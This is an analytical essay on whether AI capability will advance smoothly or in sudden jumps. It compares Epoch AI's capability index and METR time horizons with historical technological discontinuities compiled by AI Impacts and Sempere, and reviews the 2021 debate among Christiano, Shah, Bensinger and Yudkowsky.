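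In Epoch AI's newest fit, which uses data up to September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with about 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line starts in mid-September 2024 at 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By 9 November 2026, the reasoning line reaches 168, while the non-reasoning line, if extended, would be at about 146. The initial jump accounts for fewer than five points of that nearly 22-point gap, and the lasting increase in growth rate accounts for the rest.

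The faster growth on Epoch's index is about two years old, and it is unclear how long it will last. The land speed record also rose many times faster than before for just over two years, when jet-car drivers were competing for it in the 1960s, but then rose very slowly.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index implies. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, which developers can train models on by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

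Another objection applies to the whole exercise. *General capability*, an essay on a forecasting forum, argues that benchmark scores have no meaningful vertical axis. On this view, a step from 130 to 135 need not be as large an improvement as a step from 150 to 155, any more than equal steps in IQ are equal amounts of intelligence. By contrast, a 4,000-ton ship is twice the size of a 2,000-ton one. Stretching the upper part of Epoch's scale would keep the models in the same order, but it would make recent progress look faster and change the size of the jumps. METR's measure avoids part of this problem because its unit is time.

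### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

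chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x measures how far the model's ability exceeds the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, x is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. METR assumes that x falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length, so the horizon is the length at which x reaches zero.

The horizon grew from about two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 revision gave a similar doubling time of about 196 days over the full series, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are longer. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives 129 days since 2023, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a METR figure of 4.2 months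 since late 2024. Four months is a reasonable summary of the recent doubling time.

On this measure, o1-preview did not jump ahead of the trend. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, the horizon had risen from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every eight and a half months. The horizon for o1-preview was 22.2 minutes, a gain that would have taken two months at the earlier rate but took nearly three. Compared with the trend between the same two earlier models, o1-preview was therefore 1.7 years ahead on Epoch's index and slightly behind on METR's measure. Both results are noisy, and METR's interval for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes.

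The uncertainty is much worse for the strongest models. METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the logistic curve helps to explain why. METR can locate the curve's 50% point well only if it has some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Suppose a model completes 90% of four-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks, and none of the tasks is longer than 16 hours. Extending the curve puts the model's horizon at 64 hours. If there are twenty 16-hour tasks, one more success would raise the model's success rate on them to 80% and its horizon to about 170 hours.

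*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the logistic assumption almost guarantees a continued exponential trend, because solving one more long task raises the estimated horizon so much. This is a fair warning about any single point near the top of the plot. But the assumption does not determine how quickly the horizon doubles, and METR's own estimates of the doubling time have changed a good deal.

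METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut problems, and that AI does far worse on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some data on research tasks. Between March and October 2026, its AI agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

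A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's pace, though the horizon itself is much shorter than METR's. The same curves put the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete four times out of five, at roughly 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These 80% figures are very rough because they are extrapolated a long way from tasks of at least two hours. But they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend would predict. The measured pace of AI progress can therefore depend heavily on the success rate chosen.

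### What a ten-year jump would take

The *Great Eastern* was about six times the size of the largest warship, a lead equal to 416 years of growth at the slow rate of warships. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings, so if AI time horizons double every four months, the same lead equals about ten months of growth.

The next table shows how big an advance would have to be to count as a moderate discontinuity of ten years if it came immediately after the previous record.

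| Trend | Rate of growth | Advance worth ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest British warship, 1637 to 1855 | 0.43% a year | 4% larger |
| Time horizon, full series | doubles every 7 months | about 145,000 times longer |
| Time horizon, recent pace | doubles every 4 months | about a billion times longer |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 140 points higher |

A billionfold increase from 16 hours would mean tasks that take people more than eight million working years. The figure for Epoch's index is just as far out of reach. The weakest model in its table, a small chatbot from April 2023, scores 54, and the record in November 2026 is 174, a range of only 120 points.

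As with image recognition, the lack of ten-year jumps is therefore almost no evidence that progress is smooth. Other measures of AI are also changing quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead counts in months, using Epoch's index to measure progress for Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model of spring 2026. By AI Impacts' rule, eight months of progress in two is a jump of six months. A jump that size would be too small to notice for ships, but it could give someone preparing for a particular AI ability six months less than they expected.

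A second alternative is to ask how surprising an advance was, given the usual scatter of records around the trend. Epoch's prediction intervals test this, and the test works the same way for fast and slow trends. It is also closer to what Grace judged when she called a discontinuity robust.

### When a test turns steady progress into a jump

Benchmarks usually report the share of problems a model gets right, and that share can rise sharply while the model's ability rises steadily. In this invented example, x in the logistic formula increases by two every two months.

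| Month | x | Pass rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | – |
| 2 | −4 | 2% | +2 points |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | +10 points |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | +38 points |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | +38 points |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | +10 points |

A reader who saw only the pass rates would conclude that little happened for four months, then there was a breakthrough, and then progress stalled. The test hides progress until a system is nearly good enough to pass, just as counting Atlantic crossings would have hidden early gains in aircraft range.

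The effect is stronger when a model must get many steps right in a row. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six times in ten. A gain of two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. With only ten attempts each, some of the difference between the models could be luck.

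Games can produce similar results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The trend in Epoch's index rises by only 7 points in that time.

ARC-AGI-3, a more dramatic case, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test). The table treats these scores as pass rates, converts them back into x, and adds Epoch AI's index for the same models. Astra's index score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

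| Model | Date of result | ARC-AGI-3 score | x | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | −5.3 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 | 169 |

Measured by x, the best score rose by 4.5 in the four months to July and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, or about one unit a month in both periods. These results are consistent with steady improvement, but three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the first score is so close to zero that a tiny change in it would move x noticeably. The index also rose by about 7 points in each period.

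The logistic curve explains the shape of this rise better than its speed. On OpenAI's research tasks, x rose by only 1.0 to 1.3 in seven months, while on ARC-AGI-3 it rose by almost six in less than six months. One possible reason for the faster rise is that the test's puzzles are alike, so a model that learns how to approach one can soon solve many. Another is that developers work hard on a famous benchmark. Astra's other results were more ordinary. It gained 6 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a combined index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company. OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on a test of computer use.

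Scores also depend on the harness. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% on another ARC Prize harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. Comparing July's 30.2% with 99.9% would show a far bigger jump, but more than half of it would come from the change of harness. ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like one.

### Have the newest models left the trend?

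AISI also measures the length of cyber-security tasks that models can complete by themselves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these two models are part of a new, faster trend.

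AI Impacts usually started a new trend after two surprising points in a row, but AISI's caution seems wiser here. The two models appeared close together, and two high results from one season can show that the level has risen but not how fast it will keep rising. In June, Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5 on Epoch's index, less than a point above the existing trend line, which gives some support to that caution.

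The records since then are harder to dismiss. Astra's 169 in September was nearly 4 points above the line, though within the prediction interval. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By AI Impacts' rule this is a jump of only about two months, because the previous record was already high:

size in years = (174 − 169) / 14.2 − 0.18 = 0.17

Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it. Its score is at the very top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date, which runs from 164.4 to 173.9. Epoch had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved them by about a point on average, so it is uncertain whether the model is inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but stress that it is just one data point. The model also ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's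 *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

One possible cause of faster growth is that AI now does some of the work of developing AI. Globaia, an organisation that charts global trends, cites a 5 November 2026 assessment in which METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR adds that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

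The index should soon provide a better test. If the trend of the last two years continues, the best score in May 2027 will be about 175, barely higher than Fable 5.2's. If growth has doubled to 28 points a year, starting from Fable 5.2's score, the best score will be about 188.

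## How often trends jump, and which ones do

It will take months to learn whether the newest AI models have departed from their trend, but researchers can already count how often older technologies did. The table compares the cases so far.

| Measure | Steady or abrupt | Main cause | What ended or changed the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest warship, 1637 to 1946 | Mostly steady, with changes of growth rate | Demand for heavier guns and armour | A treaty slowed it, then aircraft took over the battleship's job |
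| Largest ship of any kind | Abrupt in 1858 | One engineer's ambition, and iron hulls | Too little traffic to fill the ship |
| Passenger speed across the Atlantic | Steady for liners, abrupt in 1919 | Aircraft gained enough range | Too few people would pay for supersonic travel |
| Weapon speed across the Atlantic | Abrupt in 1957 | A missile must be very fast to fly far | The data end in 1957 |
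| Land speed | Steady overall, with a burst from 1963 to 1965 | Jet engines and two rival drivers | Air resistance, and no product that needs such a car |
| Official airspeed | Mostly steady | Jets replaced propellers | Heat, and competition from missiles and satellites |
| Altitude | Abrupt in 1918 | A gun meant to frighten Paris | Rockets went far higher |
| Infantry weapons (Kott's score) | Fairly steady, but accelerating | A succession of new weapons | No end yet |
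| Explosive power by weight | Steady, then abrupt in 1945 | Nuclear fission | Growth became much faster |
| Single algorithms | Long pauses and abrupt gains | New methods | Some methods are already the best possible |
| Compute needed to train AI | Apparently steady | Many small gains, and perhaps one large one | No end yet |
| AI ability (Epoch's index) | Fairly steady, with a possible small jump in 2024 | Reasoning models | Faster growth since 2024 |

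No single cause explains the abrupt cases, but the reasons trends ended are more alike. Battleships, giant passenger ships, supersonic airliners, record-breaking cars and fast jets all stalled mainly because fewer people had a use for the next step, even though engineers could often have taken it. A measure such as ship size can also depend heavily on some other need. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Why Navy Ships Are Big*, a warship is mainly a platform for guns, aircraft or missiles, and it is big because those weapons and aircraft are bulky.

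### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

Twelve cases are too few for a base rate. In its 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. Grace judged 20 of the 88 robust, and 14 of those 20 were of at least a century. Those 14 came from only ten events, because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts three times because AI Impacts used slightly different definitions of the tallest structure.

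Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. Grace's other count, of 37 trends, gives the same percentage.

The next table lists the ten events. The last column, calculated from AI Impacts' data, shows the size of each jump, assuming the earlier trend was exponential.

| Year | Event | Measure | AI Impacts' size in years | Size on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
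| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | about 8,500 | same |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Largest ship | 416 | same |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | about 200 |
| 1866 | Second working cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | about 12 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | about 60 |
| 1919 | First nonstop Atlantic flight | Crossing speed | 351 | about 100 |
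| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span | 132 | about 54 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | same |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Weapon speed across the Atlantic | about 500 | about 28 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic | Warmest superconductor | 140 | about 33 |

The George Washington Bridge in New York has a main span of about 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record. Its designer relied on a new, unconfirmed theory that long bridges could have much thinner decks. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. In 1987, a material called YBCO raised the record for that temperature from 35 to 93 kelvin, though physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

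Measured against an exponential trend, five of the ten events are jumps of less than 100 years of progress, and the Atlantic flight is at about 100. The second cable's jump shrinks most because the trend by then includes the first cable, which had already multiplied the speed of a message by 32. The missile's jump is 28 years against AI Impacts' own baseline of 1937 to 1945, when crossing speeds were rising very quickly, and about 80 years against a trend starting in 1919. If only the four events clearly above 100 years count, seven of the 38 trends (18%) had a large robust jump.

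AI Impacts may still have chosen the right curves, since a straight line may well describe bridges best. But consistently preferring exponential curves removes at least five entries from the list, and Grace wrote that she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### Years, records and progress

To get a starting estimate for another technology, a forecaster has to turn these counts into a rate, and the rate depends on the denominator.

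AI Impacts calculates that trends had, on average, one large robust discontinuity per thousand years. It worked out a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so superconductors, with one such jump in about 80 years, raise the average a great deal, while the tallest structure, with one in about 12,000 years, adds very little.

Pooling all the years gives a much lower rate, which AI Impacts puts at about 0.02% a year, apparently counting discontinuities of every size. If so, the 88 discontinuities are spread over about 440,000 years of trends. About 350,000 of those years belong to the altitude trend, which starts in the Stone Age, so the pooled rate mostly describes a time when nobody was trying to send anything high into the air.

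A given new record has a 1.4% chance of being a large robust discontinuity. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total improvement, or 38% among trends that had at least one.

Suppose a field makes as much progress in a decade as other fields make in a century. The next table gives its prospects over the coming decade on each basis, assuming that an ordinary field sets one record a decade, roughly the average for the Royal Navy's largest ships, and that the fast field sets ten.

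| Basis | Ordinary field | Field ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per calendar year | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% per year's worth of ordinary progress | 1% | 10% |
| 1.4% per new record | 1.4% | 13% |
| 14% of all progress | 14% | 14% |

The last row instead gives the chance that a trend passes a particular level, such as human ability at a task, during a large jump. That chance doesn't depend on how long the trend takes to reach that level.

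Measuring the rate of jumps per calendar year makes sense if jumps come from events outside the field, such as wars or rich patrons, which don't arrive sooner when engineers work faster. The First World War led to the Paris Gun, and one man's ambition led to the *Great Eastern*. If jumps come from research, each advance is another chance for one, so it is better to measure the rate per record or per unit of progress. Superconductors and the atomic bomb fit this description, though the bomb also needed a war.

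The chance of a large jump per record is hard to apply to AI. Lately the leader on Epoch's index has usually changed within about three months, a pace that would produce about forty records in a decade. If each record had a 1.4% chance of being a large robust jump, the chance of at least one would be 43%. That is probably far too high, because a field that sets records so often tends to set them by small margins.

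The threshold for a "large" jump also has to depend on how fast the field moves. AI Impacts sets it at a century of progress at the trend's earlier rate. The 10% and 13% in the table make sense only if the threshold for a fast field is ten years of progress at that field's own rate, since that equals a century of ordinary progress.

### Which measures jump most

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measure. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but is not the whole purpose of the product. A performance measure, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes closer to that purpose.

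| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

These counts include discontinuities that were not robust. Trends in the size of objects jumped most often, more than five times each on average. One plausible reason is that a builder can always make one feature extreme by giving up others, as Brunel did when he built a ship too big for its trade. It is harder to make a product suddenly much better overall at what it is for.

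The difference between types is less impressive given where the jumps came from. Ships and tall structures account for 46 of the 88 discontinuities, and many of these come from counting the same object in more than one trend. The Empire State Building, for example, appears in four. AI Impacts also had only three measures of overall value, such as the price of books. It found no discontinuities in them, but Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure, so the team could easily have missed some.

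Korzekwa leaves many ship and building records out of his own study of major advances. He thinks these records were set mainly because somebody had the means and desire to build something big with materials and methods that were already available. The history of tall structures supports this view. The Egyptians raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Builders' abilities must have changed a great deal in that time, but the height record doesn't reflect those changes.

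Leaving out the eight trends for ships and tall structures modestly changes the main result. Seven of the remaining 30 trends, or 23%, still have a large robust discontinuity, and eight of the ten events remain on the list. The number of discontinuities per trend, counting all sizes, falls more, from 2.3 to 1.4.

Atlantic crossings are also overrepresented. Four of the ten events were jumps in how fast people, messages or weapons crossed the ocean, where new machines had to reach a minimum range before they could compete. Most discontinuities came after 1800, perhaps because the records are better, but they have not obviously become more frequent since then. Of the nine robust events after 1900, including moderate ones, seven came by 1960.

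### Jumps and changes of pace

By Grace's count, progress sped up or slowed down sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Sharp changes of pace were therefore more common among the 20 trends that had a discontinuity, where at least 14 had one, than among the other 18, where at most one did.

Superconductors show both effects. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBCO, and AI Impacts puts the rate afterwards at 5.7 kelvin a year. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace didn't judge printing a robust discontinuity, partly because with counts taken only once or twice a century, data points are often a century ahead of any smooth curve.

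Grace suggests that anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link is a product of the measuring rule. Suppose a trend suddenly begins to grow k times as fast, and the next record comes T years after the last one. Measured against the old rate, that record is ahead by:

size in years = (k − 1) × T

If growth becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes after five years, the rule gives a discontinuity of 45 years, even though there was no jump. A sharp acceleration will therefore often produce a discontinuity in the data. This does not explain the cases in which a clear jump came first and fast growth followed, as with explosives after 1945.

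Korzekwa finds the same pattern in other technologies. Telecommunications performance, which combines capacity and distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and every six months on average for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960.

He suggests that a first version leaves many easy improvements for others to make, and that engineers learn faster once they have a working example. But he calls this pattern less reliable than his finding about poor first versions, and gives computer chips as a counterexample. Their performance kept growing at a remarkably steady rate while manufacturers changed the underlying technology several times. The *Great Eastern* and the tallest pyramid are also counterexamples, since decades of stagnation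 followed the ship and millennia followed the pyramid.

### Poor first versions

Korzekwa thinks it is normal for the first version of a technology to be barely useful, as the first Atlantic flight and the first telegraph cable were. The first ship to use steam on an Atlantic crossing was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough of the drug to save the first patient. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

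Korzekwa's explanation is that engineers racing to do something for the first time improve whatever the task requires and neglect the rest. A team that insists on a practical machine from the start has a harder problem and will probably lose to one that doesn't. Theodore Maiman, for example, built the first laser while his competitors were pursuing designs with more obvious uses.

If this is right, a record can jump without a similar jump in usefulness. In its first weeks, a new technology may be far ahead on one measure but have no practical value, which gives people some time to react. That time can be short, though. The first laser eye surgery came within 18 months of the laser's invention.

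Korzekwa adds that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one. Arc lamps and explosive flashes had made artificial light much brighter before the laser. Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel through very long wires, which eventually led to the cable's failure.

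He thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. If the patterns are independent and equally reliable, that implies about 84% confidence in each. His examples also came mostly from candidates for discontinuities, so they may not represent technology in general.

### Fifty technologies from a general list

AI Impacts chose trends that it thought likely to contain large jumps, so its 32% is not an estimate of the rate for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps, and read briefly about each one. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, so 24% of the technologies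 had a big one.

Sempere guessed that a closer study would find a third of the twelve big ones to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would be four in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' rate. In the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Korzekwa tested the guess on the eight technologies that his team had also studied. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three. Applying that three-in-seven rate to Sempere's twelve gives about five in 50, or 10%. The two estimates are close, though eight technologies are a very small sample.

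The weak point of this method is that each verdict depends on judgement. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, rates aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. AI Impacts started its airspeed trend with their first flight and found only one moderate jump afterwards. The two results don't conflict, because AI Impacts excludes advances that start from zero and Sempere includes them. Sempere also warns that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. But he also thinks that requiring robustness excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after printing.

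His estimate of the yearly rate needs some care. Leaving out printing, whose jump came in 1450, he counted the years from 1750, or from a technology's start if that was later, to its first big discontinuity. The average for the other eleven technologies was 88 years, which he converts to about 1% a year. But this applies only to technologies that eventually had a big jump. The 38 others went all that time without one, and their years belong in the calculation too. If they had all existed from 1750 to 2020, the rate would be:

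11 / (969 + 38 × 270) = about 0.1% a year

The figure 969 is the total number of years the eleven technologies went before a big jump. Some of the others date from after 1750, so the true rate is somewhat higher. Even so, a quite different sample gives a yearly rate close to AI Impacts' figure, though that rate covers big jumps of any kind, not only robust ones.

One reader of *a prior for technological discontinuities* rejected the exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight a researcher can find a measure on which almost any development looks continuous. The reader thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for people outside the field. Progress in large ships may have looked smooth to European shipbuilders, but the reader doubted that it looked smooth to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not made sudden changes look gradual. He counted radar as a discontinuity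 even though it went through several wartime versions, because German submarines quickly became much less effective.

### A jump at one particular point

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some time in its history. But people who worry about a jump in AI usually mean one that happens when AI first reaches roughly human ability. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Shah had started from about a 5% chance that AI would have a sudden, enormous effect at that point. He illustrated this figure by supposing that only the atomic bomb, out of twenty technologies, had such an effect; he did not measure it.

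Shah gave several reasons for going well below 5%, before adjusting for the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong. Researchers had worked on AI for sixty years and were putting great effort into it, so they had probably found most of the easy breakthroughs. Nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump in AI the way nuclear physics did with the bomb. The jump in question, from modest AI to AI that could overpower humanity, is also far larger than most of those on Sempere's list.

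The historical record only partly supports the argument about effort. AI Impacts found no substantial jumps in chess programs, particle accelerators or telecommunications, all of which attracted a lot of work. But the Atlantic crossing record jumped in 1919 even though several teams were competing for it. Shah's point about causes is also less reassuring than it sounds, as he partly admits by mentioning hindsight. In 1937, eight years before the atomic bomb, nobody could have pointed to nuclear fission either.

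Shah also went through Sempere's twelve big discontinuities and disputed several. Petroleum use rose sharply once it replaced other fuels, but that happens whenever a better product appears, even if heating or travel doesn't suddenly improve. The type of transistor on Sempere's list was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Shah accepted printing as a jump of the kind that matters for AI, and rockets and aluminium more tentatively, which makes three of the 50 technologies, or 6%.

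AI Impacts' figures allow a rough check on Shah's starting point. In its trends, 14% of progress came in large robust jumps, so any given level of ability had about a 14% chance of being reached in one. But by Sempere's 8% estimate, those trends had such jumps about four times as often as the technologies he studied. If jumps, where they occur, cover a similar share of progress in both groups, the chance for an ordinary technology is about 3.5%. A forecaster who distrusts the robustness test and uses Sempere's 24% instead would get about 10%.

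## Whether evidence from hardware carries over to AI

Sempere and Shah disagreed about how often technologies jump, but both thought the answer mattered for AI. Some others in the 2021 discussion doubted this. If they are right, even a perfect historical record of ships, aircraft and bombs would be of little use for forecasting AI.

### Expecting AI to improve like other technologies

Christiano expects a technology to keep improving as it has been, and a new technology to improve the way technologies usually do. He accepts that trends sometimes break. But batteries, solar panels, microscopes and computers have stayed on trend in so many years that he thinks a forecaster should start by expecting the same of the next year.

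Christiano gives two reasons why a small idea rarely has a large effect. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and where the rewards are large, many people are already doing that work. The Wright brothers got ahead partly because few others were trying to fly, since the first aeroplanes were worth so little. By the time aircraft were important, an industry was improving them. He thinks AI already has such an industry.

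The economist Robin Hanson had defended a similar view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, Hanson expected many people to invent and improve many things over decades or centuries, building on one another's work, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Nobody can name the moment when industrialisation happened. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks unlikely, but his argument about innovation doesn't depend on that.

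Christiano tested his own view on Go, a case that Yudkowsky had used against it. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points stronger than the system of 2012 with which Christiano compared it:

lead = 3,200 / 200 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years

After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that overstate the strength of programs trained against themselves, Christiano estimated the jump in Go at about ten years of progress, roughly twice his first estimate. That would barely make it a moderate discontinuity, and AI Impacts found none of that size in chess. He attributes the jump to developers having put very little effort into Go before. His rule therefore applies mainly to fields where many people are already working, and he expects AI to make fewer sudden jumps as more people work on it.

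Shah defended drawing conclusions about AI from other fields. If newly discovered facts rarely have a large and immediate effect in field after field, Shah thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that some unidentified cause makes such effects rare and probably operates in AI too. One could instead respond that every field is different, so the pattern proves nothing about AI.

Shah compares it to guessing whether a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her should put the chance below 10%, because most people don't have one. If they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, they should raise it a lot. Shah had found no comparable fact about AI, so he saw no reason to raise his starting figure of about 5%.

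### Studying the thing itself

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks this approach relies on the wrong evidence. He imagines an alien telling people in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day let them build bombs that can destroy a city. Past sizes of ships and buildings would be almost no help in working out whether the first such bomb might also destroy the Earth, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. He argues that what the first human-level AI can do likewise depends on how reasoning works, and that once we know we are dealing with a machine that can reason, it makes no difference that the first steam engine didn't take over the world.

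Bensinger prefers to compare AGI with humans. Our brains evolved in a world without laboratories, yet they can do biochemistry and particle physics, and our species came to dominate the planet. Yudkowsky also groups AGI with humans and natural selection, though he admits these cases are too few and too different for proper statistics.

The argument from evolution, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, is that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but the first increase had fairly dull results while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to design technology, so a small change could improve that ability enormously, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness and would already have made any such easy improvement. Yudkowsky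 answers that humans evolved to chip flint and outwit each other, and the same mental abilities happened to be general enough for building nuclear plants.

The history of machines gives Christiano's reply some support. The Paris Gun broke the altitude record by a wide margin when nobody had been trying to raise it, whereas liners competing for the Blue Riband gained speed a little at a time. But language models acquire many abilities that developers don't aim at directly, as by-products of learning to predict text, and those abilities could still improve suddenly.

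Shah thinks the disagreement depends on whether AGI involves anything like the new physics of the atomic bomb. Nobody would expect something special to happen when ordinary bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium. He sees no sign that the human brain differs in kind from an artificial neural network, so he sees no reason to treat human-level ability as a special point either.

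A reader of the discussion offered a helpful comparison with the Sun. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that gravitational collapse could have kept the Sun shining for far less time than geologists thought the Earth had existed. Somebody in 1870 could therefore have suspected that a much richer source of energy existed, without knowing what it was or studying trends in explosives. Yudkowsky and Bensinger treat the human brain as similar evidence about AI. But as the reader pointed out, Kelvin's calculation showed that known energy sources were not enough. Nobody has produced a comparable proof that a scaled-up version of existing AI could not match a brain.

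### What old technologies can still teach

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found Bensinger's argument fairly compelling but thought Bensinger underrated history, for three reasons. Different fields may share deep regularities, such as the laws of statistics. History may show that great leaps of insight are rare, which would make researchers more likely to reach AGI by a route that doesn't need one, if such a route exists. It may also reveal common forecasting mistakes, such as exaggerating how different a new technology is from an old one.

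Bensinger replied that none of this would have helped much in 1800, because people can't predict how powerful a bomb will be from knowing that leaps of insight are rare. He also thought that even rough physics would be more useful than correcting for one bias and then for its opposite.

He seems right about bias, since forecasts of space travel were at first far too cautious and later, in Stine's case, far too bold. Evidence about effort and insight is more useful because it concerns how suddenly researchers will reach a given ability, while Bensinger's bomb example concerns what happens after that.

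Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's reasoning would also apply to countless start-ups. If he gave a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance because it depends on unknown facts about the world, he didn't see how to avoid giving more than 5% to the start-ups' promises, which also depend on physical facts and can sound plausible on their own. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical products, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving them.

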